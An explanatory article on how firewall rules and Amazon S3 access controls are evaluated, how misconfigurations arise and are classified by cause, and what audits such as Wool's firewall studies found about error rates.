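# Misconfigured firewalls and cloud access policies: how common the errors are and what causes them

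## How firewalls and cloud storage decide who gets in

A firewall is a device or program that sits between two networks, usually an organisation's own network and the internet, and passes or drops traffic between them according to rules an administrator has written. Cloud storage services control access to files in a similar way. Customers of Amazon S3 (Simple Storage Service), a product of Amazon Web Services (AWS), keep files in named containers called buckets and write rules about who may list, read or change the contents. Both systems apply the rules literally, and the result can differ from what the rules' author intended. Security researchers call that a misconfiguration, and they use the same word for a setting that breaks a published security standard. The author may have misunderstood which of two rules takes precedence, or whom a rule covers. Some authors grant broad access on purpose,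 and others leave an unsafe default unchanged. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how each system uses its rules to allow or refuse access, and firewalls and S3 do this differently.

### What a firewall rule contains

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that each carry the addresses of the sending and receiving machines and a port number for each end. A port number identifies a program on a machine. Web servers conventionally listen on port 80 or 443, and SSH, a program for logging in to a machine remotely, listens on port 22. *Firewall Access Policy Rule Sets*, a chapter in the manual for Firewall Builder, a program for writing firewall rules, lists the standard fields of a rule as source, destination and service, where service means the protocol and port numbers. Each rule also has an action, normally to accept or drop the packet.

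A single field in a firewall rule can cover one machine or many. In *Algorithms for Analysing Firewall and Router Access Lists*, Hazelhurst explains a Cisco router rule that accepts TCP packets from only one machine, at the address 20.9.17.8, to only one other, on ports 23 to 27. A mask after each address, in this case 0.0.0.0, sets how much of the address must match. If the administrator writes 0.0.255.255 after the source address instead, the router ignores the last two of the address's four numbers, and the rule accepts packets from 65,536 addresses instead of one.

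Network engineers call a list of such rules an access control list, or ACL. Amazon uses the same name for something else in S3, so the terms "router ACL" and "S3 ACL" distinguish the two.

### First-match

*YANG Data Model for Network Access Control Lists (ACLs)* (Jethanandani, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), a standards document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a router ACL as an ordered list of rules. In this method, called first-match, the device compares a packet with each rule from the top, carries out the action of the first rule that fits, and skips the rest. If no rule fits, the routers that Hazelhurst describes reject the packet.

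Suppose that a supplier's staff need a web page on a company's payroll server, and that a thief has taken one of the supplier's laptops. The company's administrator writes three rules:

| Position | Source | Destination | Service | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the missing laptop, 203.0.113.7 | payroll server | any | deny |
| 2 | the supplier's network, 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255 | payroll server | TCP port 443 | accept |
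| 3 | any | any | any | deny |

A packet from the missing laptop to port 443 matches all three rules. Rule 1 comes first, so the firewall drops the packet. If the administrator swaps rules 1 and 2, the firewall applies the accept rule first and the thief reaches the payroll page, even though the wording of the rules hasn't changed. The swap doesn't affect other traffic. The supplier's other laptops still get in on port 443, and the missing laptop is still blocked on port 22, where only deny rules match. Swapping rules 2 and 3 instead would shut everyone out, because the rule that denies everything would come before the accept rule.

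Two rules overlap when some packets match both, and they conflict when they decide those packets differently. Rules 1 and 2 conflict, while rules 1 and 3 overlap without conflict because both deny. Rule order therefore matters only for packets that match conflicting rules, and an administrator who tests the list with ordinary traffic may never send such a packet.

What a whole rule set permits, once all its rules are combined, is its effective access. Hazelhurst calculates it by turning the list into one logical expression. Write m1 for "the packet fits rule 1", and so on. An accept rule contributes "the packet fits this rule, or the rest of the list accepts it". A deny rule contributes "the packet does not fit this rule, and the rest of the list accepts it". An empty list accepts nothing. The three rules in their original order then come to

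accepted = (not m1) and m2

and with rules 1 and 2 swapped they come to

accepted = m2

The deny rule for the laptop no longer appears in the expression. Hazelhurst's prototype converted a list of just over 430 rules from a commercial internet provider into such an expression in about 20 seconds. An administrator could then ask which packets the list accepted on a given port, or what a proposed change would let in. Answering those questions by reading the list is much harder, especially for someone who inherited it.

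Under first-match, administrators use rule order deliberately, usually by putting a narrow exception above a broad ban. In an example from *Defensive Measures*, a page of course notes from Portland State University, one rule accepts SSH connections from a single address and the next drops SSH connections from everywhere else.

### Stateless and stateful rules

The payroll example covers packets in only one direction, but to load a web page, the browser sends a request and the server sends packets back. How a firewall handles the returning packets depends on whether it keeps a record of connections.

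A stateless rule applies to each packet on its own. The firewall has no record of earlier packets, so the administrator has to write one rule for the outgoing traffic and another for the replies. Deng, Pu and colleagues, in *Beyond the Horizon*, give the example of a network whose users should be able to visit outside websites and do nothing else:

1. Permit TCP packets from internal machines to port 80 of external machines.
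2. Permit TCP packets from port 80 of external machines to internal machines.
3. Discard everything else.

Normally this works. A user's computer picks a random high port, say 42000, for its end of the connection, the web server answers from port 80, and rule 2 lets the answer in. If an outsider tries to reach an internal machine from a random high port, the packet matches neither of the first two rules, and rule 3 blocks it. But senders choose their own source ports, so an attacker can send a packet from port 80 to port 3389, which Windows uses for remote desktop sessions. That packet matches rule 2, and the firewall lets it through because it cannot distinguish a packet that opens a new connection from a reply.

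This failure occurs because rule 2 covers more packets than the replies it was meant for. First-match plays no part, since the rules are in a sensible order and have no surprising conflicts. Many stateless firewalls can narrow such a rule by checking the markers in a TCP packet that show whether it starts or continues a connection. As Deng and colleagues point out, some switches lack that feature, and it does not help with UDP, a protocol without connections that carries most lookups of internet names. A stateless rule that admits UDP replies from port 53, the port for those lookups, leaves the same kind of opening.

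A stateful rule applies to a whole connection. When an internal user opens a connection that the rules permit, the firewall records it, passes later packets that belong to it, and discards any packet that neither belongs to a recorded connection nor starts a permitted one. It deletes the record when the two machines close the connection or, for UDP, after a period without traffic. The administrator no longer needs a separate rule to admit replies, which removes the loophole that such a rule creates. However, most stateful firewalls also accept stateless rules, and one that holds only stateless rules behaves like a stateless firewall.

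### How Amazon S3 combines its grants

S3 may apply several sets of permissions to one request, rather than a single ordered list of rules. A customer can attach permissions to a person, a bucket or an individual file (which Amazon calls an "object"). Continella, Polino and colleagues explain in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* that, by default, the account that owns a new bucket or file has full permissions over it and no other account has any. Anyone else gets access through one of three kinds of document.

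An S3 ACL is a list of grants on one bucket or one file. Each grant gives a permission to an AWS account or one of a few predefined groups, and an ACL cannot explicitly deny access. According to AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview*, the All Users group includes anyone in the world, with or without an AWS account, and the Authenticated Users group includes anyone signed in to any AWS account. READ permission on a bucket lets the recipient list the names of its files, while READ on a file lets the recipient read its contents. A stranger may therefore be able to list a bucket's files without being able to open them, or open a file by its exact address without being able to list the bucket. The "public-read" preset gives the owner full control and gives READ to All Users.

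A bucket policy is a document attached to the bucket as a whole. It consists of statements, each with an effect (allow or deny), a principal (the person, account or service it applies to), an action such as reading a file, and a resource (the files or bucket it covers). A statement can also carry a condition, for example that the request must come from certain network addresses. Wildcards let one line cover every file in a folder or every person on the internet. A user policy uses the same language but is attached to a user, group or role in the customer's account, so it needs no principal.

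AWS now recommends using policies instead of the older S3 ACLs. New buckets have ACLs disabled by default, so they don't affect who gets access. Older buckets may still have ACLs enabled, and owners can enable them on any bucket.

To combine all this, S3 adds the permissions together and then subtracts the refusals. AWS's *IAM Policies and Bucket Policies and ACLs! Oh, My!* states the condition exactly: S3 grants a request only if at least one of the mechanisms allows it and none of them denies it. In the notation of the firewall example, with a1, a2 and so on for the allows that fit a request and d1, d2 and so on for the denies,

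accepted = (a1 or a2 or …) and not (d1 or d2 or …)

This method is called deny-overrides. The order of the policies doesn't affect the result, as AWS's *Evaluation logic* confirms for Amazon's notification service, which uses the same policy language.

AWS denies requests in two ways. A request that nothing allows fails by default, which AWS calls an implicit deny, and a single allow overrides it. A written deny statement is an explicit deny, which no allow can override. Administrators used to firewalls can make two mistakes in S3. They may end a bucket policy with a rule that denies everything, which is harmless at the bottom of a firewall's list but cancels every allow in a bucket policy. They may also try to make an exception to a ban by adding an allow statement, which doesn't work wherever it is placed, because the exception requires narrowing the deny statement itself.

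### The order of evaluation

S3 does follow a sequence of its own, though customers cannot alter it by rearranging their statements. It first checks whether a block on public access forbids the request. AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request* then describes three contexts, each of which belongs to a different owner:

1. In the user context, S3 checks that the requester's own AWS account has given the requester permission. If the same account owns the bucket or the file, S3 evaluates the bucket policy and the ACLs at this point too. The step applies only to users within an AWS account, so an anonymous visitor skips it.
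2. In the bucket context, for a request about a file, S3 searches the bucket owner's policies for an explicit deny and refuses the request if it finds one.
3. In the object context, S3 evaluates the permissions that the file's owner has set.

The separate contexts matter because a request can involve three parties. AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request for an object operation* gives the example of Jill, a user in one account who requests a file owned by a second account, in a bucket owned by a third. Jill's own account must permit the request, the bucket's owner must not have denied it, and the file's ACL must grant her access. Within a single account, an allow in either the user policy or the bucket policy is normally enough, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. Large customers can also set upper limits on access, such as a policy for the whole organisation, and a user then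 gets only what both the limit and the ordinary policies allow.

Suppose a company owns a bucket and every file in it. The bucket has ACLs switched on and doesn't block public access. Someone uploaded the file drafts/budget.pdf with the public-read preset, so its ACL grants READ to All Users. The bucket policy has two statements. One allows an outside accountant's AWS account to read every file in the bucket. The other denies any request from outside the company's office network to read files in the drafts folder.

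A stranger at home requests drafts/budget.pdf without an AWS account, so the user context does not apply. In the bucket context, the deny statement applies because the file is in the drafts folder and the request comes from outside the office. S3 returns an "Access Denied" error. Neither the public ACL nor the order of the two statements in the policy changes the result.

Without the deny statement, the stranger would get the file. The bucket policy doesn't mention strangers, but the ACL on that file allows them, and one allow is enough. An administrator who checked only the bucket policy would see a grant to the accountant and might well conclude that nobody else outside the company could read anything.

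Once restored, the deny statement also blocks an employee who works from home, even if a user policy gives that employee every S3 permission on the bucket. It blocks the accountant too, except when the accountant is in the office, and the company may not have intended either restriction.

### The block on public access

Because one forgotten grant can open a file, AWS offers S3 Block Public Access, which overrides the other access controls. It can apply to a bucket, an AWS account or all the accounts in an organisation, and AWS has switched it on for new buckets since April 2023. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* lists four settings, two for ACLs and two for policies. BlockPublicAcls makes S3 reject new public ACLs, and IgnorePublicAcls makes it ignore all public ACLs, including existing ones. BlockPublicPolicy makes S3 reject new bucket policies that grant public access.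 RestrictPublicBuckets limits a bucket that already has a public policy to AWS's own services and authorised users in the owner's account.

When settings at different levels disagree, S3 applies the most restrictive combination. An account-wide block therefore holds even if a bucket's owner turns off the bucket's own block, and it overrides public settings on individual files. Another reason AWS recommends the account level is that a bucket policy can give users the right to change that bucket's block, so anyone allowed to edit the policy could use it to remove the protection. In the budget example, an account-wide block would keep the stranger out with or without the deny statement.

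S3's block on public access relies on a formal definition of "public". An ACL is public if it grants anything to All Users or Authenticated Users. S3 treats a bucket policy as public unless it grants access only to fixed values, such as named accounts or limited ranges of network addresses. A range counts as limited if it contains no more than about 16.8 million addresses (a /8), so a policy open to that many machines can still count as non-public. A company that publishes its website from a bucket has to relax the block.

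One public statement also makes S3 treat the whole policy as public. AWS gives the example of a bucket policy with three statements, which grant access to AWS's logging service CloudTrail, to a second customer's account and to everyone. Because of the third statement, S3 blocks the second account as well as the public when RestrictPublicBuckets is on. Deleting the third statement restores the second account's access.

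The block leaves the underlying ACLs and policies unchanged. If an administrator lifts it, perhaps to publish a single file, every public grant it suppressed takes effect again.

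## What counts as a misconfiguration, and how its cause is established

Security researchers judge whether a setting is wrong by comparing it with either the owner's intention or an outside set of rules. A setting can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

### Two standards

*Understanding BGP Misconfiguration* (Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson, 2002), a study of the routers that direct traffic between the networks of the internet, counted an event as a misconfiguration only if the network's operators had not intended it. One large network had for a long time put loops into the route descriptions it sent out. Most operators would consider this undesirable, but it was deliberate, so it did not count as a misconfiguration. Operators had no universally accepted practices to measure against, so the researchers had to check each suspected error with the network involved.

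In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2004) examined rule sets from 37 corporate firewalls without knowing the companies' policies, or even which machines were web servers and which were desktops. He therefore judged the rule sets as an external auditor would, looking for 12 settings that violate industry guidelines, such as letting any service enter from outside or letting more than five machines manage the firewall. He admits that the limit of five is somewhat subjective, and a company with a good reason for a sixth machine would still be counted as having an error.

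Checking against an outside rulebook can also miss errors that matter to the owner. In the budget example, the statement denying access from outside the office locked out the accountant, whom the company had meant to admit. An auditor looking for excessive access would have found nothing wrong with that statement.

Suppose two S3 buckets have the same policy, which lets anyone list and read the files. One bucket holds a company's website and the other holds the passports of a travel agency's customers. If we judge the policy by what the owner intended, it is right for the website and almost certainly wrong for the passports. Both buckets break a rule against public buckets, but only the passport bucket breaks a rule against publishing personal data.

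Some cloud storage buckets are public by mistake and others on purpose. *Stratosphere* (2023) describes a program that finds buckets by guessing their names. Among the public buckets the researchers collected was one in which a travel agency exposed over 8,000 travel documents, including passports. The paper also notes that owners often make buckets public deliberately, to run websites or share data sets. The researchers did not open the files, so they relied on file names to tell mistakes from deliberate choices. They reported ten exposures that looked serious and got six replies, but five of the ten buckets stayed public. One of those five belonged to a property management company that had replied that it knew about the issue. An outsider cannot tell whether the company had accepted the exposure or had not got round to fixing it.

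### Five causes

A precedence error occurs when the author is wrong about which of several matching rules takes effect. An administrator who assumes that a firewall's deny rules always take precedence, as they do in S3, might put the supplier's accept rule above the deny rule for the missing laptop. The thief can then still reach the payroll page, even though the administrator understands each rule correctly on its own.

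A scope error occurs when the person writing a rule is wrong about which people, machines or actions it covers. Someone who grants READ on a file to S3's Authenticated Users group, thinking it means the company's own staff, opens the file to anyone with an AWS account. Wool describes a firewall version of this error. Administrators name a set of addresses and write rules assuming that all of them lie on one side of the firewall, when the set includes addresses on both sides.

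An over-grant gives the access its author intended, but that access is broader than is safe or needed. For example, an administrator might open every port to a supplier because finding out which ones the supplier uses would take a day. An over-grant is an error only when judged against an external standard. It matches the owner's intention, so a study that defines errors as departures from that intention cannot count over-grants.

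An unsafe default is access left open by a setting that the policy's author never chose. Wool examined Check Point's FireWall-1. In version 4.0 and earlier, three settings were on by default, and they let internet name lookups and network diagnostic messages pass from anywhere to anywhere unless an administrator turned them off.

A slip occurs when the author knows the right setting but enters another by accident, such as 203.0.113.70 instead of 203.0.113.7 in the rule for the missing laptop.

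Different errors can allow the same access but may need different remedies. The thief gets in whether the administrator misplaced the deny rule or mistyped the address in it. Software that compares the address with an inventory of laptops could catch the typing error but would not help an administrator who misunderstands rule order.

### A test that separates the causes

Since the rules don't record what their author was thinking, someone has to ask. The test has three steps:

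1. Work out the effective access and show it to the author in concrete terms, for example "anyone on the internet can open this file". Ask whether the author meant that.
2. If the answer is yes, check whether the access is broader than is safe or needed. If it is, the cause is an over-grant. If it isn't, there is no error.
3. If the answer is no, ask what the author believed the rule did. An author who never made a choice left an unsafe default. One who had the right rule in mind and entered a different one made a slip. One who misjudged whom or what a rule covers made a scope error, and one who understood each rule but was wrong about which of them decides made a precedence error.

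Researchers should show people the access before asking about it, because people's general impressions are unreliable. In *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin asked 65 students at Columbia University whether their Facebook settings reflected their attitude to privacy, and 95% said yes. The students then stated which of 12 kinds of information they wanted to show to, or hide from, four groups ranging from friends to strangers. The researchers had created a Facebook profile to represent each group, and a program checked what each profile could see. The program flagged every post that seemed to contradict the student's wishes, and the student decided whether the contradiction was real.

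All 65 students confirmed at least one contradiction. Of the 1,191 they confirmed, 778 exposed something the student wanted hidden and 413 hid something the student wanted to show. The students said they would do nothing about 76% of them, which suggests that some stated wishes were weak. Madejski and colleagues did not ask what the students had believed each setting did, so their numbers, from late 2010, show the mismatch but not its cause.

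In *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025) instead asked 195 Facebook users what they expected 18 of their settings to be, then showed them the real values. Every participant was wrong about at least one, and many expected their settings to be more restrictive than they were. But a user can be wrong about a setting and still be content with it, and on average the participants felt neutral about their settings. To identify a cause, a researcher needs to ask the same person both what they believe a setting is and what they want it to be.

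### Hard cases

Twilio's *Incident Report* (2020) describes an attack that was possible because staff had not properly reset a temporary permission. Twilio, which sells communications software, keeps program files in a public S3 bucket so that its customers' web pages can load them. In 2015 it added a folder that the public could read but not change. Five months later, while fixing a problem with a build system, staff temporarily let the public write to the folder as well. On 19 July 2020 an attacker used this access to replace one of the files with a version that contained malicious code. Twilio received an alert about eight hours later.

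The answer to the first question can change over time. In 2020 Twilio plainly did not want the public to have write access. The staff who made the change may well have wanted it for an afternoon, in which case the opening began as an over-grant. If they thought they were admitting only the build system, it began as a scope error. Twilio's report does not establish which was the case. The policy statement was labelled "AllowPublicRead" but also allowed writing, so anyone who skimmed the policy later could easily have misread it. None of the five causes covers a failure to undo a change, so the most consistent treatment is to classify an opening by what its author believed at the time and to record separately that it outlasted its purpose.

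Copied rules are hard to classify for another reason. When Twilio checked its other buckets, it found that a backup of the original one had a copy of the policy, with the same opening. Someone who pastes a policy from a tutorial to get a website working may have thought only about whether it makes the site work. If they thought the policy opened a single folder when it opened the whole bucket, that is a scope error. If they knew it opened everything, it is an over-grant. If they never considered the matter, it is closest to an unsafe default, because the tutorial's writer picked the setting. Mahajan and colleagues found a similar routing incident, in which a network announced addresses that belonged to a router manufacturer, apparently because the manufacturer had used its real addresses as examples in its documentation. They counted such announcements as slips, but the operator may not have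 known that the example addresses needed replacing.

The test also fails when nobody can find the person who wrote the rule. An administrator who inherits a firewall can say whether the company wants the access now, but can only guess what a predecessor believed.

### Three sources of evidence

Researchers can rarely question the person who wrote a rule. Most of what they know about misconfigurations comes from configuration audits, in which they read the rules, or from scans, in which they test what a stranger can reach from outside. To find out what people believed when they wrote a rule, researchers have to question them or give volunteers a task with a known goal.

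| Cause | Configuration audit | Scan from outside | Questions or set tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence error | Shows conflicting rules, but not what the author expected | Shows only the resulting access | Can establish it |
| Scope error | Shows broad rules, but not what the author expected | Shows only the resulting access | Can establish it |
| Over-grant | Shows broad access, but not whether the author meant it | Shows only the resulting access | Questions can establish it; tasks rarely can |
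| Unsafe default | Shows a setting that still has its original value | Shows only the resulting access | Questions can establish it; tasks can if they start from the defaults |
| Slip | Sometimes shows a value that closely resembles the right one | Occasionally shows the same | Can establish it |

An audit reveals more about the rules than about why they were written. An auditor can see that two rules conflict or that one never takes effect, but the author may have created the conflict deliberately, for example by placing a narrow exception above a broad ban. Defaults are easier to identify, because the auditor can compare a setting with the manufacturer's original value. Even then, the administrator may have considered the default and decided to keep it, which would make it an over-grant.

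Scans reveal the least about causes. If a stranger can open a file, the cause could be a forgotten ACL, an overly broad bucket policy or a decision to publish the file. Scans also miss errors that lock people out, because a bucket that wrongly blocks its own users looks private from outside.

In an experiment with a set task, the researcher fixes the goal in advance, so any departure from it is an error and nobody has to infer what the rules' author intended. The researcher can also vary one thing at a time, for instance by giving two groups the same rules and changing only how conflicts between rules are resolved. But volunteers aren't under pressure from suppliers waiting for access or managers who want a site working quickly, so their results are weak evidence about excessive access grants or the share of firewalls in use that contain an error.

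### Asking the operators

The routing study by Mahajan and colleagues is a good model of how to combine observation with questions. It covers the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the internet's separately run networks use to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. A mistaken announcement can send traffic the wrong way or cut off a network, but it doesn't give a stranger permission to open a file, so the study's numbers don't carry over to firewalls or cloud storage.

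The researchers collected announcements from 23 observation points for 21 days, from 26 December 2001 to 15 January 2002. They reasoned that deliberate policy changes usually last, while people notice errors and correct them, so they treated any change that lasted less than a day as a possible error. They looked for networks that announced address blocks they should not have, and for networks that passed on routes against their own policy. They then emailed the operators involved in each incident to ask whether it was a misconfiguration, whether it had disrupted connections, and what had caused it.

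They found 3,748 suspected incidents of the first type, called origin incidents, and got useful answers about 1,102 of them. Operators confirmed 945 of these (86%) as misconfigurations. The other 157 were intentional, mostly backup arrangements that took over after a failure, tests, or moves to a new provider or location. Where routes were passed on against policy, operators confirmed 211 of the 245 incidents they explained, also 86%.

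Mahajan and colleagues then sorted the confirmed errors into slips, where the operator had the right plan but carried it out wrongly, and mistakes, where the plan itself was wrong. Among the origin incidents, their categories add up to 510 mistakes and 245 slips, with 190 that they could not assign. They had expected mostly slips. In the largest group, 431 incidents, operators announced routes assuming that their internet provider would filter them out, and were surprised to learn that the announcements had reached the rest of the internet.

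The classification is less precise than these numbers make it look. When in doubt, the researchers classed an error as a slip, and 90 of the 245 slips were errors that operators admitted but did not explain. They also classed route leaks caused by router software during a restart as mistakes, although these did not come from an operator's misunderstanding.

One common mistake resembles a scope error. Operators wrote rules that let their routers announce a customer's addresses without requiring that the route lead directly to the customer. When the direct link failed, the rules still allowed the announcement of a roundabout route through another provider, and the network began to carry traffic its operators had never intended it to carry. This mistake caused 46 of the 211 confirmed errors of its type. The study has no category for misunderstood precedence. If an operator put the lines of a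 router ACL in the wrong order, the error could have been classified as "bad ACL or route map", which the researchers counted as a slip.

About 70% of the origin incidents went unexplained. Roughly 30% of the emails bounced, and many others reached people who had left the organisation or had no connection with it. Mahajan and colleagues argue that the unexplained incidents probably resemble the rest, because their own connection tests and the operators' answers gave similar rates of disruption, 11% and 12%. That comparison supports their estimate of the damage, but it doesn't show that the unexplained incidents involved the same kinds of error. The one-day limit would also be a poor way to find access errors, since the one at Twilio lasted more than four years.

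Some slips can be identified without asking anyone, because a mistyped number often resembles the right one. *BGP Typo* (David and Shavitt, 2023) reports that, in public routing records, such typos affected tens of networks and hundreds of address blocks at any given time. It also reports that a simple algorithm can detect most of them with almost no false alarms. Precedence errors can't be detected this way, because each rule looks correct on its own.

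The share of suspected errors that turn out to be deliberate can be very different in another field. In *Why Eve and Mallory (Also) Love Webmasters*, Fahl, Acar and colleagues (2014) wrote to people whose websites had invalid certificates, the files by which a site proves its identity to a browser. Of the 495 webmasters who explained the problem, 330 had set up the certificate that way on purpose and 165 by accident. Among those who did it on purpose, one ran a development site that no customer visited, and another trusted certificates he issued himself more than those from commercial issuers. Only 755 of the 8,549 people who received the email completed the survey, and some may have been too embarrassed to admit an accident. Even so, counting every invalid certificate as an accident would have greatly overstated the number of accidents.

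### Rates need a denominator

The causes of the origin incidents look different when the unit of counting changes. One incident could involve a single address block or nearly a thousand, and Mahajan and colleagues counted both ways:

| Type of error | Share of 945 incidents | Share of 7,122 address blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 54% | 37% |
| Slips | 26% | 51% |
| Not assigned | 20% | 12% |

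Most errors were mistakes, but slips affected more addresses. One common slip was leaving out part of the command that controls which internal routes a router announces. This accounted for only 43 incidents but affected 2,294 address blocks.

A similar problem affects firewalls. The rule sets that Wool collected contained between 5 and 2,671 rules, with an average of 144. He recorded whether each firewall had each of his 12 errors, so one bad rule had the same effect on the score in a list of thousands as in a list of five. Suppose that administrators get each rule wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a firewall with n rules contains at least one error is then

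1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rule has a 1% chance of being wrong, a firewall with 5 rules has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and one with 144 rules has about a 76% chance, even though the administrators are equally careful. Rates per organisation rise with size for the same reason, because a company with a thousand buckets has many more chances to get one wrong than a company with two. Madejski and colleagues' finding of errors among all 65 students is a rate per person, and it would have been the same if each student had got only one post wrong.

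Error rates for buckets can be calculated over all buckets or only public ones. *Stratosphere* found file names that suggested sensitive data in 10.6% of the public buckets, or about 1% of all the buckets it found.

The choice of standard also changes the denominator. Suppose an audit finds 100 settings that break a rulebook, and the people who wrote them attribute 10 to misunderstood precedence, 30 to other accidents and 60 to access they granted on purpose. Misunderstood precedence then explains 10% of the errors if every rulebook violation counts as one, and 25% if only the 40 unintended settings do.

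## Error rates in corporate firewalls

Companies keep their firewall rule sets confidential, so few researchers have been able to count the errors in them. Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University gained access to some through his work on a commercial program that audits firewalls. He published two studies, in 2004 and 2010, of how often corporate firewalls broke security guidelines. The newest rule sets in them date from 2005, so the results describe an older generation of equipment.

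### The 2004 audit

Wool's *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* checked 37 Check Point FireWall-1 rule sets from 2000 and 2001 for 12 kinds of violations of industry guidelines. The owners included telecommunications, financial, energy and healthcare companies, as well as research labs and academic institutions.

Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Every firewall had at least one error, and all but one had at least two. The average was about 7.7 errors per firewall, calculated from Wool's separate averages for older and newer versions of the software.

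The two most common errors were also the most debatable. One was the use of zone-spanning objects, the address sets described earlier that lie on more than one side of the firewall. The other was an outbound rule that lets internal users connect to any destination. Administrators usually write such a rule to give staff free access to the internet. But more than 86% of these firewalls joined more than two networks, and the extra one was typically a "demilitarised zone" (DMZ), a separate segment for servers that the public can reach. The rule then gives staff access to the DMZ as well as the internet. Often the rule also lets the DMZ servers connect to the internal network, so an intruder who takes over a public web server can reach internal machines too.

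Wool considered the results dismal even without those two errors. Almost 80% of the firewalls allowed both "Any" service in from outside and insecure access to the firewall itself, through unencrypted protocols such as telnet. His chart shows each error separately, so the figure may mean that each appeared in almost 80% of firewalls, not that almost 80% had both.

### The 2010 audit

The 2004 sample was small and included only one manufacturer's firewalls, and eight of the 12 errors could occur only on those firewalls. *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) therefore covers 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's PIX. Wool replaced the old list with 36 errors that can occur on any firewall. Of these, 21 concern incoming traffic, nine outgoing traffic and five traffic between internal networks. The remaining error is a type of rule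 that Wool considers risky in itself.

| Error | Share of the 84 firewalls |
|---|---|
| More than 256 addresses can send email directly to the internet | over 80% |
| Staff can use peer-to-peer file sharing | over 60% |
| A rule has "any" as both its destination and its service | over 60% |
| Internet name lookups can reach more than 256 internal addresses | over 45% |
| Outsiders can connect to Windows file and printer sharing | 42% |

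Some of these entries depend on a threshold. A company has to let the public reach its web and mail servers, and Wool could not tell which machines those were. He reasoned that hardly any network has more than 256 servers of one type, so a rule that opens more than 256 addresses is almost always badly written. Wool's *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2018), a technical report first issued in 2009, lists all 36 definitions. In it, he concedes that the most common error, unrestricted outgoing email, may be appropriate in a small company.

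The risky rule has the form "from somewhere to any, allow any service". The source can be a single machine, so a firewall with such a rule isn't necessarily open to the whole internet. Wool also counted the rule when other rules cancelled some of its effect. The 60% figure therefore reflects the rules as administrators wrote them, and the effective access may have been narrower.

As in 2004, he recorded only whether each error was present. To avoid counting one rule several times, he ignored a specific error if the same rule had already triggered a more general one. For example, a rule that allows every service also allows telnet, but he counted it as one error. He counted telnet as a second error only if a separate rule allowed it.

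Wool concluded that firewalls were still badly configured. The two audits can't show whether they had improved, because the lists of errors differ. One error, letting in "Any" service from outside, is nearly the same in both. Almost 80% of firewalls had it in the 2004 audit, while the 2010 chart places it below Windows file sharing, and so below 42%. The drop may be a real improvement, but it may also reflect the 30 Cisco firewalls, which had fewer errors in general.

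### Complexity as a predictor of errors

Both audits found more errors in larger and more complicated rule sets. Wool measured complexity from the number of rules, the number of network objects (named sets of addresses that the rules refer to) and the number of interfaces, which are the firewall's connections to separate networks. His 2004 formula was

RC = rules + objects + interfaces × (interfaces − 1) / 2

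The last term counts the pairs of networks between which traffic can pass, so a firewall with four interfaces adds six. Wool then fitted a line to the 37 firewalls and got

errors ≈ ln(RC) + 1.5

where ln is the natural logarithm and the errors are out of 12. The average RC was 1,121, for which the formula predicts 8.5 errors. For the simplest firewall, with an RC of 30, it predicts about five.

This formula didn't suit the Cisco firewalls, which had a separate list of rules for each interface and no separate database of objects. Wool also thought that it gave interfaces too little weight, since a firewall with 12 of them scored only 63 points more than one with three. For Check Point firewalls he changed it to

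FC = rules × interfaces + objects

This roughly measures how long the configuration would be if an administrator copied the whole rule list onto each interface, as a Cisco PIX would require. For the PIX itself, FC is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, because every file has a few tens of standard lines that have little to do with filtering. The new line, fitted to all 84 firewalls, was

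errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(FC) − 10

with errors now out of 36. The median Check Point figures were 79 rules, 4 interfaces and 572 objects. A firewall with exactly those values has

FC = 79 × 4 + 572 = 888

errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(888) − 10 ≈ 8 × 2.95 − 10 ≈ 13.6

or about 14 of the 36 errors. When Wool calculated FC for each Check Point firewall separately, the median was 1,117, because a firewall with a typical number of rules need not have a typical number of objects. The formula then gives 14.4. The median Check Point firewall did in fact have 14 errors.

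The prediction is less reliable for an individual firewall. At an FC of 888, the range within one standard deviation of Wool's fitted line is about 8 to 21 errors. The formula also fits Cisco firewalls badly. Their median FC was 315, which predicts 10 errors, but their median number of errors was 6.

By the 2004 formula, the same firewall with 79 rules has an RC of 657 and about 8 of the 12 errors on the old list. That is two-thirds of the list, compared with less than two-fifths of the new one, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the two lists contain different errors.

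### What the correlation says about cause

In the mailing-list discussion *FW appliance comparison*, Wool (2006) argued that complex firewalls have more errors because people cannot keep track of a large configuration, and he advised keeping configurations small. The correlation between complexity and errors is consistent with that explanation, but it could also have other causes.

A longer rule list is more likely to contain an error even when its administrator is just as careful. Wool would have had to count errors per rule to show that complexity itself confuses people, but he deliberately ignored how many rules contributed to each error.

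A firewall's age could cause both complexity and errors. In the 2004 audit, firewalls running on Sun computers, the most expensive platform, were if anything the worst configured. Wool had expected them to be the best, because their owners probably had more skilled staff. He suspected that they tended to have longer histories, a succession of administrators and more complex rules. Old rules that nobody dares to delete would lengthen the rule list and leave access open, even if every administrator understood the list well.

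Errors can also add to complexity. BizTech's *Manage Your Firewall Rulebase Closely* (2011) describes an organisation with more than 700 rules, over 40% of which never matched any traffic. In a list that long, an administrator may struggle to tell whether a requested rule already exists, and so add a duplicate.

Replacing a single "allow any service" rule with 20 narrow ones makes a firewall safer but its rule set longer. Short rule sets can also have many errors, and two of the 2004 firewalls with an RC below 100 had six or more. The correlation between complexity and errors appeared despite these effects, so complexity may matter more than the fitted line suggests, at least for administrators who are trying to write narrow rules.

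Wool recommends giving a new part of the network its own firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one. This assumes that complexity causes the errors. His formula predicts about 22 errors for one firewall with an FC of 10,000, and about 14 each, or 140 in all, for ten firewalls with an FC of 1,000. It therefore does not predict that the company would have fewer errors to fix, although many of the 140 would be the same error repeated, and each would expose a smaller part of the network.

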